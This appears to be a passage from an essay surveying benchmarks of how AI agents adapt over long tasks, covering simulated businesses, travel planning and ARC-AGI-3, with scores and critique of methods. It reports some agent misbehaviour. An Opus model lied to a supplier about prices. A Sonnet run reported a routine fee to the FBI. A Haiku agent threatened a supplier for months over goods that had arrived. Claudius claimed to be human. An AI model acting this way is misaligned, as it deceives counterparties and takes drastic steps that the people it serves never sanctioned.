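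On 19 April, the airline quietly changes the aircraft, and an advisory follows. The assistant should then choose new seats. On 26 April, Li Wei asks it to finish all the bookings that day because she will be unavailable afterwards. Over the next two days, forecasters become confident that a typhoon will hit the Kansai region, which includes Kyoto, Osaka and Nara, on 11 and 12 May, so the itinerary the assistant has just booked no longer works.

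The assistant's instructions allow it to book refundable hotels within the budget, but it must ask before changing a confirmed booking or reordering several days. A good assistant would work out an alternative for the Kansai days, check its cost against a running total, save the new plan, warn Li Wei and wait for her approval.

The seven models in the test typically failed to save an alternative plan. They had received the forecast as a message, so the failure can't be due to the change being hidden. They also failed to choose new seats, to keep a running total, and to mention the mother's passport before choosing flights. The passport omission isn't a failure to adapt, because the expiry date was in the files from the start.

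In addition, no run got credit for refusing a fraudulent email that asked for a visa fee, though this doesn't mean that every agent paid. According to *VibeLifeBench*, the checks with the most weight usually require a lasting record, such as a note or a calendar entry, so an agent that ignored the email or only objected to it in conversation may have got no credit.

### How much of a low score comes from change

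Claude Opus 5 scored 32.5% on VibeLifeBench, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 30.1%. *VibeLifeBench* attributes the low scores partly to changes that agents didn't notice, but its breakdown of the checks only weakly supports this. Opus 5 passed 32% of the checks on updating the plan after changes and recovering from them, about the same as on safety and privacy (31%) and slightly more than on bookkeeping (28%). If unannounced changes were the main difficulty, the pass rate on the change-related checks should be clearly the lowest. These categories are rough, though, because the researchers sorted the checks by keywords in their names.

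Strict record-keeping rules may account for some of the missing points. Every model almost always failed the checks that require a specific record linking several stages. Agents did write notes, but rarely in the required form. The benchmark has no human score, so it's unclear how often a competent human assistant would pass these checks.

Performance also declined during the task. Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the checks tied to individual stages in the first third of the timeline and 37.7% in the last third. Every other model dropped by a similar amount. Agents may lose track of their plans as records accumulate, or an early mistake may spoil later work. But the later checks might also be harder, since they include more of the disruptions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could move the same disruption, such as the change of aircraft, from the first week to the last and compare the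 results.

Longer simulated periods didn't make the tasks harder. The correlation between a task's length in days and its score was only 0.02. Quiet weeks pass in a single stage, so a three-month task may involve no more work than a three-week one.

The instructions for the Japan trip make it less clear that the benchmark measures initiative, because they tell the assistant to read everything at the start of each stage and to check the current state before relying on it. An agent that follows these instructions will find many silent changes without having to suspect that anything is wrong. A harness could also look up every booking at each stage and show the model what has changed. If scores rose sharply with such a harness, the models' main weakness would be in looking for changes. The reaction to the typhoon suggests that the weakness is instead in responding to them, in which case scores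 would barely rise.

### The four questions applied

| Benchmark | Length: many dependent steps? | Change: would a fixed plan fail? | Learning: does the score isolate the use of feedback? | Complexity: does it rise in controlled steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | Yes | Often, but only because of what is unknown at the start | Partly, by comparing rounds of feedback | No |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Yes | Yes; conditions also change in ten tasks | No | No |
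| OS-Omni | Many steps, few minutes | Often, for the same reason as in AgencyBench | No | No |
| Gaia2 | Moderately | Yes, in tasks with outside events | No | Partly, by adding noise to the same tasks |
| AdaPlanBench | No, about six rounds | Usually, because of hidden restrictions | Partly, because success usually requires it | Yes, for the number of restrictions |
| VibeLifeBench | Yes | For part of the score | No | No |

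VibeLifeBench comes closest to the conditions in Aampe's claim because it combines long tasks with hidden changes and conflicting demands. It also needs a non-adaptive baseline more than the others do. An agent that read the files on 17 April, wrote a complete plan and ignored everything afterwards could still earn points for arranging the insulin letter, mentioning the passport and staying within the budget. If such an agent scored 25%, Opus 5's 32.5% would reflect very little adaptation, whereas if it scored 5%, most of Opus 5's score would depend on responding to events.

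Gaia2 has the most useful design for isolating one source of difficulty. Froger and colleagues reran a subset of 160 tasks with random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam. Because the tasks are otherwise the same, a lower score in the noisy version is evidence that the disturbances caused the drop. VibeLifeBench could apply this method by running the Japan trip with and without the typhoon and comparing only the checks that both versions share. A third version could immediately send agents a message about the aircraft change, to measure how much their scores drop when nobody tells them about it.

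## Simulated businesses where early decisions have late effects

In a simulated business, money, stock and reputation carry over from one decision to the next. An agent that spends its money on lamps nobody wants can't buy better ones the following week, and a supplier it annoyed in March may refuse to help in June. By contrast, an assistant that forgets to choose new seats for the Japan trip loses the points for the seats but can still earn the others. Simulated businesses involve limited resources and mistakes that the agent can't undo, both of which are rare in METR's tasks.

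Early mistakes can also cost more than late ones. Suppose the lamp shop earns 20% a month on its stock and reinvests everything. An agent that wastes $100 at the end of January finishes the year $743 poorer (100 × 1.2¹¹ = 743), while one that wastes $100 at the end of December finishes only $100 poorer. This compounding stops once the shop has all the stock its customers want. Until then, the agent may not learn for months how much a decision mattered.

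Most of these simulations use money as the score. Unlike a pass rate, money has no fixed maximum, so these benchmarks can still distinguish between strong models once all of them can run the business competently.

### Vending-Bench in 2025

The best-known example comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated and real businesses. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had agents run a single vending machine:

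1. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day.
2. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. GPT-4o writes their replies, using real information about each company.
3. The agent orders by email, and the goods reach its storeroom a few days later.
4. It tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
5. The simulator calculates each day's sales from prices, variety, weather and the day of the week. The agent reads the results the next morning.

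A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, meaning its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. The harness showed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but the agent could store notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. It increased its net worth in only three of the five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours and with no preparation, ended with $844, less than Sonnet's average.

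Many of the failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed, though it had spent only $24 of its $500, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent months threatening a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived. These runs support Aampe's prediction about late and ambiguous feedback, at least for models of early 2025.

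Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits didn't cause the collapses. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. However, the correlation rises to 0.81 when one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is excluded, so the low figure is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears.

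The timing of the collapses is better evidence, but it mainly rules out growing input as the cause. Once the memory is full, the oldest text drops out and the input stops growing. An agent that collapses weeks later may still have forgotten something important. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad and never reread them.

### Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena

The leading models now mostly avoid those collapses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores models only on their bank balance at the end. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms of a deal, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deteriorating.

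In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol at $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Opus 5.5, less than its predecessor's. These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

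Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's balance of $15,515. But a person starting with no knowledge of the simulation might earn far less. The only human in the original test scored below Sonnet's average.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut each other, trade or cooperate, but each is scored separately. Andon Labs ran three models six times alone and then four times against each other.

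| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Rivals take customers from even a perfect shopkeeper, so the lower balances don't show that the agents adapted badly. A useful test would be to put a simple fixed-price program in the same games and measure how much it loses.

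The agents earned part of their money dishonestly. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused, so Opus told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Lying after the refusal counts as adaptation if adaptation means using feedback to improve a score. An owner who wants an honest business would need to include honesty in the score.

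### A startup with dishonest clients

In Vending-Bench, an agent that sets a bad price sees sales fall the next day. YC-Bench (He et al., April 2026) is designed to delay the consequences of decisions. The agent runs a startup for one simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff to them and pays salaries that rise with every completed contract.

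About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive rewards, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the reward. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures, but the harness deletes everything older than 20 turns except the agent's notes.

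Honest clients become more valuable over time because repeated successes build trust, which can halve the work in later contracts. But working for one client reduces the trust of the others. The best agents concentrated on one or two clients early and could then finish more contracts each month. Their lead was visible after about 60 days.

He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Five made a profit on average, but only three consistently finished above $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 $1.21 million, while GPT-5.4 also exceeded $1 million.

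He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to detect dishonest clients. Half the models accepted contracts from these clients more often than they would have by choosing at random. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent wrote no note about avoiding any client, even though agents were told that some clients were unreliable and that they should check clients' histories.

Other agents worked out what was wrong but didn't act on it. Grok 4.20 noted that it had only a month's money left, then took a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. It averaged seven active contracts, and 41% of its failed contracts would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them.

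Conflicting guidance partly explains Sonnet's mistake. He and colleagues told every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, but also explained that this divides the employees' effort. Sonnet had evidently concluded that the advice was bad, so its failure was not acting on that conclusion.

Opus 4.6 did much better. It identified dishonest clients by about turn 25, kept a list of them in its notes and chose contracts partly by each client's past success rate. That is close to the kind of learning Aampe says language models lack, although Opus did it through written notes. In one run, though, it accepted a contract in August from a client already on its list.

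### What three runs can establish

Opus's worst reported run ended with $750,000, while Grok averaged $14,000 and went bankrupt twice. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three runs.

Three runs can't show whether Opus is better than GLM-5. One of Opus's runs ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. That difference is 13 times the $60,000 gap between the two models' averages, so one unlucky run could easily have reversed their order. Three runs are also too few to measure the risk of rare disasters, since even a model with a 50% chance of bankruptcy in each run would survive all three one time in eight.

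Each model ran three times, each time in a different random version of the market, so a bad result could come from a hard market or a bad decision. Running a model several times in the same market would separate these causes.

He and colleagues also found that using notes was the strongest predictor of success. With 12 models, this could simply mean that stronger models take more notes. Sonnet 4.6 updated its notes more often per turn than GLM-5 and still went bankrupt in two runs out of three. Testing whether the notes themselves help would require running Opus without them.

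### Real shops

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a real vending machine business at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the machine lost money at first. Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and employees talked it into steep discounts.

The original Vending-Bench couldn't reveal that last weakness because it simulated customers with a formula that responded to prices and weather, so they couldn't make up stories to get discounts. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real vending machines when it added refund demands and manipulative suppliers to Vending-Bench 2.

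In the project's second phase, Claudius worked with an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which Andon's founders discuss in *Reality*, from the podcast Latent Space. Adding a supervisor makes the two phases hard to compare as a test of learning. If profits rise, the new system works better, but Claudius may have learned nothing from the discounts it gave.

Andon Labs has continued with other real businesses. By August 2025, it had installed seven vending machines, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and compete to make the most real profit. Eight of the listed businesses had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses are still weak evidence about the agents.

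Feedback can be very slow in a real business. Observer reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Rent alone, at $7,500 a month, would use up the money in just over 13 months. If Luna chose the wrong products in the first week, Andon Labs can't rerun the year with different ones.

### Adaptation or a good opening

An agent can make a profit without adapting much. In YC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four steps every turn: accept a contract, assign all eight employees, start the work and advance the clock. It took 12 contracts from dishonest clients and failed all of them. It still finished with an average of $394,000, nearly double its starting money and more than most other models.

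He et al. compared the agents with a greedy program that always accepts the highest-paying contract and assigns everyone to it. The program ignores past failures, so it is close to a non-adaptive baseline, but a weak one because dishonest clients offer high rewards. A program could instead pick one client at random at the start and work for that client whenever possible. It would fail badly if it picked a dishonest client, but about two times in three it would pick an honest one and get much of the benefit of growing trust without learning anything.

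*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger program for comparison. Its agents ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The program estimated demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocked weekly and tried out different prices. It finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan and beat the program in all three runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan, and none of their 12 runs matched the program.

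Four of the five recent models did worse than this program, which applies a simple, standard method for managing stock in a complex environment. All 15 runs made money. Because the program responds to sales, a model that lost to it may still have adapted, but less skilfully.

Shi and colleagues also looked for improvement over time. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth in assets was lower in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. They don't treat this as proof that agents failed to learn, since weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash showed a clearer failure to learn. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units remained. It corrected the mistake, then repeated the same four impossible orders on day 168.

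All three simulations test long-running work well, because hundreds of decisions depend on earlier ones. They differ more in how much their conditions change. In Vending-Bench 2, a supplier can close without warning, so a fixed ordering schedule could fail. In YC-Bench, a client's honesty never changes, so an agent that identifies the dishonest clients in March can use the same list until December. None of the main comparisons increases complexity in controlled steps, and the Arena adds its competitors all at once.

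Testing for learning requires a different control. A simulator can copy a business exactly, so a tester could save a Vending-Bench 2 run on day 60 and continue it in two ways. In one copy, the agent carries on as usual. In the other, it uses what it has learned so far to write a schedule of orders, prices and restocking for the remaining 305 days. A program then follows the schedule without showing the agent any results.

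Suppose the first copy ends the year with $9,000. If the second ends with $8,500, most of the profit came from what the agent knew by day 60. If the second goes bankrupt in the autumn because its supplier closed, the agent's later decisions kept the first in business. Starting another schedule on day 1 would show how much the agent learned in the first two months.

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust even when a shelf is empty, so an agent could beat it just by restocking sensibly. A third copy should therefore keep the supplier and prices from day 60 but reorder each product whenever its stock runs low. The agent's lead over that copy would measure how much the agent gained by revising its strategy.

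## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

A language model's training data includes a lot about shops, so an agent's profit in a simulated business may come more from that training than from anything it learned during the run. Other benchmarks reduce this advantage by hiding the environment's rules, which the agent has to work out by acting and observing the results.

### Games without instructions

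ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A short prompt tells it to win, but it has to work out what the keys do, what the shapes represent and what counts as winning.

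Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the agent to combine new rules with those it learned earlier. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so general knowledge helps little.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, and a typical person might not finish them all.

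The score depends on how many actions the agent uses. For each level that the agent completes,

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. The foundation's paper prints the square outside the brackets, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text sets the limit at 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives the version above.

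Suppose the median successful player finishes a level in 20 actions. If an agent spends 20 actions finding out what the keys do and another 20 reaching the exit, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. An agent that needs 25 actions scores 64%. One that needs 16 would score 156%, but the maximum is 115%. Official tests stop an agent after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

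Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 5/15. An agent that scores 25%, 64% and 115% on the first three levels and fails the other two gets

(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 1.15) / 15 = 33%.

The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15 or 40% here. This stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

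Because of the squaring, an agent can work out the rules and still get a low score. An agent that finished every level of every game using twice as many actions as a human would score only 25%.

### The rise in scores during 2026

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep.

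Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. This one uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation grows too long, it condenses the history (this is called *compaction*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

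| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Other companies have since caught up. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores may also come from that kind of harness. Some recent models still score low, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

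### Two readings of the harness gap

OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

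The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids. On a long level, the model would lose the results of its first experiments while it still needed them.

OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. On this reading, the official harness repeatedly erased what Sol had learned during the test.

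TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues the opposite, that the surrounding software mattered more than the model's reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the scores come from different harnesses.

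ARC Prize originally refused to use special harnesses for official scores. It argued that a generally intelligent system wouldn't need help tailored to a task, and it had evidence that such help doesn't transfer. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its results in July, ARC Prize defended using one standard setup for every company as the fairest comparison.

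Since Astra's release, ARC Prize has treated the two harnesses as measuring different things and reports both scores. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

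The case against tailored harnesses doesn't apply well to the Provider Adapter, because compaction contains no strategy for these games and OpenAI uses it in ordinary products. OpenAI's explanation also fits the surprising result that, in the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas a model at low effort reasons privately and the harness discards that reasoning.

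The higher score is more relevant to Aampe's claim, which is about whole agents. The 62.7% score is still useful for judging a narrower skill, deciding what to write down when everything else will be lost.

### What the near-perfect scores establish

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones used for official scores. So the best agents do at least as well as people on these games, although they cost more. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the human testers earned roughly $13 per game plus $5 for each one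 they finished.

Astra's notes used a shorthand that it invented for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze and then added others for combat and moving patrols. This looks like the kind of learning that Aampe thinks language models lack, and it happened within a single run.

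How much the agent learned during the run is less certain. The games are deterministic, so the same moves always have the same effect, and the foundation has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The program is an open-loop policy, meaning it does not use feedback from the game, so a high score is evidence of learning only if the games are new to the agent.

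For this reason, official scores come from private games with mostly different rules. The designers also aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, so luck rarely helps. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their numbering system for colours in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it.

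A model with that training would still have to find out which rules applied in a new game, but it would start with better guesses and need fewer experiments. Chollet would therefore give it less credit for learning the rules quickly.

The early scores may also have understated how well models could learn rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% at launch, completed every level of all five. This isn't a direct comparison, because some of the puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly and the public games are easier than the private ones. But it suggests that many of the failures at launch came from trouble with visual and spatial reasoning, or from the harness, and had little to do with learning from feedback.

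ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed goals and a narrow format, unlike the real world. The games also lack the delayed feedback and shifting goals that Aampe expects to make language models fail.

### Describing hidden rules

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent shows that it has learned the rules by winning. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, instead asked agents to experiment for a long time and then write down the rules they had found. They built three environments:

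- In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a board of tiles marked A to E, each with a hidden effect. Stepping on an A, for example, wins 2 points if the total number of steps is divisible by 3 and loses 1 point otherwise.
- In Sequence Exploration, the agent enters pairs of five-letter sequences and sees how five hidden rules transform them.
- In the Alien Genetics Laboratory, it breeds creatures with three copies of each gene and has to work out how they inherit size, colour and shell shape.

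In a standard run, the agent makes more than 60 tool calls. The heaviest runs average over 400.

Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The best model averaged 14.33 out of 100, while 33 human participants averaged 26.52. People also found the tasks very hard, scoring 25.88 in Mystery Grid, or about 1.3 correct rules out of five. Because all five models date from 2025 or earlier, the comparison doesn't show whether people would still beat the best agents. Given how fast scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, it would be a mistake to assume they would.

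Some runs contain clear failures to adapt. In the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue creatures with white ones, got similar results and wrote nearly identical notes for dozens of steps. Luo and colleagues call this kind of behaviour *in-context locking*, meaning that an agent gets stuck on its early assumptions and habits.

Another experiment varied the number of hidden rules in Mystery Grid to test whether longer tasks caused the low scores. GLM-4.5 had no limit on how long it could explore.

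| Hidden rules | Score | Average number of rules found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.37% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.03% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.62% | 0.28 |

Luo and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that agents struggle to sustain their reasoning over long tasks. The last column, which shows each score multiplied by the number of rules, makes this less convincing. GLM-4.5 found almost the same number of rules every time, and its percentage fell mainly because there were more rules to find. It still found fewer than the 1.7 or so it would have found if it had handled each of five rules as well as it handled one. But one rule may have been much easier than the rest, or GLM-4.5 may have tended to stop after its first success, and neither would mean that it lost track of a long task.

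Giving GLM-4.5 more steps didn't reliably help. In Mystery Grid, its score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. Luo and colleagues got better results by clearing the history when it was nearly full and telling the agent to reread its notes, though memory management made a much smaller difference here than in Astra's case.

The scoring fits poorly with a definition of adaptation based on performance. A language model grades each description and gives credit only if it states the exact condition behind an effect. An agent that had learned to collect points efficiently but wrote "sometimes +2, sometimes −1" would get no credit for that rule. Many people can ride a bicycle but can't explain how they balance, and a test of performance should give them credit for riding.

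### Business problems at three levels of difficulty

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, raised the difficulty of a whole benchmark in steps. Their agents had 100 attempts at each of three kinds of business problem:

- In procurement, the agent buys bundles of products within a budget. After each purchase plan, it learns how good the plan was, but it never sees the formula.
- In scheduling, it assigns workers to tasks without knowing which tasks suit which workers. After each attempt, it learns about one or more problems with the assignment.
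- In pricing, it sets prices and sees the resulting sales and profits. Demand follows a pattern that changes over time, so the agent has to anticipate the next change.

Each attempt started a new conversation, but the agent could look up past results and keep notes. Each problem had 12 versions at every level. Each table cell gives the Basic, Medium and Hard scores, in that order. The maximum score is 100, and a negative score in scheduling means the agent did worse than assigning workers at random.

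| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.8, 54.5, 54.6 | 100, 69.4, 36.3 | 83.2, 68.7, 58.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3, 37.9, 35.5 | 63.5, 29.9, 16.1 | 68.8, 53.2, 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8, 38.3, 9.0 | 37.4, −4.5, 3.2 | 76.1, 69.6, 46.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1, 25.9, 10.9 | 47.6, 69.4, 36.3 | 85.6, 75.0, 66.8 |
| o4-mini | 96.4, 76.2, 60.9 | 93.3, 19.3, 19.8 | 88.2, 74.2, 49.4 |

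Every model scored lower at the Hard level than at the Basic level on all three problems. This is the pattern Aampe's claim predicts, at least for models released by April 2025. (GPT-4.1's Medium and Hard scores in scheduling are identical to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which may be a copying error.)

The reason for the decline is less clear. Fish and colleagues made the problems harder by making them bigger. With 10 workers and 10 tasks, there are 20 hidden rankings of 10 items each. With 20 of each, there are 40 rankings of 20 items, so the agent has four times as much to discover in the same 100 attempts. Any learner would probably do worse. To find out whether language models decline more than they should, a tester would need to run a good search algorithm at every level and compare its decline with theirs.

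The results also don't fit Aampe's explanation well. Aampe thinks language models can handle problems that have a fixed formula and give a clear answer after every attempt. Procurement meets both conditions, yet GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored around 10 at the Hard level. Both did far better in pricing, where conditions change. Scores on different problems aren't directly comparable, but these models evidently had trouble with something more basic than late feedback or changing goals.

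Fish and colleagues suggest that agents explored too little. In 100 attempts at each Hard procurement problem, the reasoning model o3-mini never tried more than 12 different plans. In one run, it decided after seven attempts that further exploration "does not seem advantageous" and ended with a score of 18 out of 100.

More exploration doesn't always help. When the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro how many attempts it had and that only its best plan would count, the share of different plans at the Hard level rose from 35% to 52%, but its score fell from 35.5 to 11.1. That fall could be due to chance, since there were only 12 problems. GPT-4.1 also had a higher share of different plans than o4-mini (48% against 28%) but scored far lower. Choosing informative plans seems to matter more than trying many different ones.

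### Where these tests are strong and weak

These benchmarks are the best at measuring whether an agent learns. An agent can't write a good plan for an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game before it has seen what the keys do, so an agent that doesn't adapt would score close to zero. That makes the score much easier to interpret than profit in a simulated shop, provided that it doesn't come mostly from training on similar games. An agent that doesn't adapt would probably score higher on EconEvals, since a plausible first price could earn a fair score. Its procurement and scheduling tasks also reward a single good attempt, so a lucky guess counts as much as a solution the agent reached by learning. Its pricing task is a better test of adaptation because the agent has to keep setting good prices as demand changes.

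A fixed plan would usually fail in all three benchmarks, mostly because of what the agent doesn't know at the start. Nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game moves until the agent acts, and the letters in Mystery Grid follow the same rules throughout. Only the pricing problem has conditions that change regardless of what the agent does, and those changes follow a regular pattern. An agent that has worked out the rules can therefore rely on them, whereas the lamp shop's supplier could raise its price without any pattern.

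The benchmarks vary in length. People can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, so a perfect score shows that an agent learns quickly, but not whether it could keep adapting for a month. UltraHorizon's runs are much longer. EconEvals has 100 rounds, but a bad purchase plan in round 3 doesn't reduce the budget in round 4, so mistakes don't build up as they do in a business.

EconEvals is the only one of the three that raises difficulty in controlled steps across all its tasks. ARC-AGI-3's later levels are also harder, but by design they combine several rules rather than just getting larger. This makes for better games, but when an agent fails, there is no way to tell which addition caused the failure.

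## Carrying lessons from one task to the next

An agent that works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game learns within a single run. Most benchmarks then clear the agent's memory before the next task. This lets testers run hundreds of tasks at once, in any order, and prevents one bad task from affecting another. But an agent that would improve greatly over a year gets the same score as one that is equally capable at the start and would never improve.

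A benchmark that keeps an agent's memory between tasks rewards learning only if the tasks share something the agent can discover, such as the layout of a database or an opponent's habits. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Bench* that testers can't simply join existing tasks into a series, because designers usually choose tasks that are diverse and independent.

### Where an agent can keep a lesson

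Suppose the agent in the lamp shop finds out that one supplier always delivers two days late. It could keep this lesson in three places:

- **The current context**, which is the text the model sees at each step. The lesson lasts until the session ends or the harness deletes that text.
- **Stored notes**, which include written memories and reusable procedures, often called skills. These can last for years, but they help only if the agent writes the lesson down, finds it again at the right time and acts on it.
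- **The model's weights**, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Further training could make the model allow for the delay without a reminder, but it could also overwrite older knowledge.

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write one step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where θ is the weights, s is everything the harness retains, e is the new experience and U is the rule for updating. Present agents such as Claude Code and Codex change s while they work and leave θ alone. Their lessons are therefore in the context or in notes.

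### Gain, transfer and forgetting

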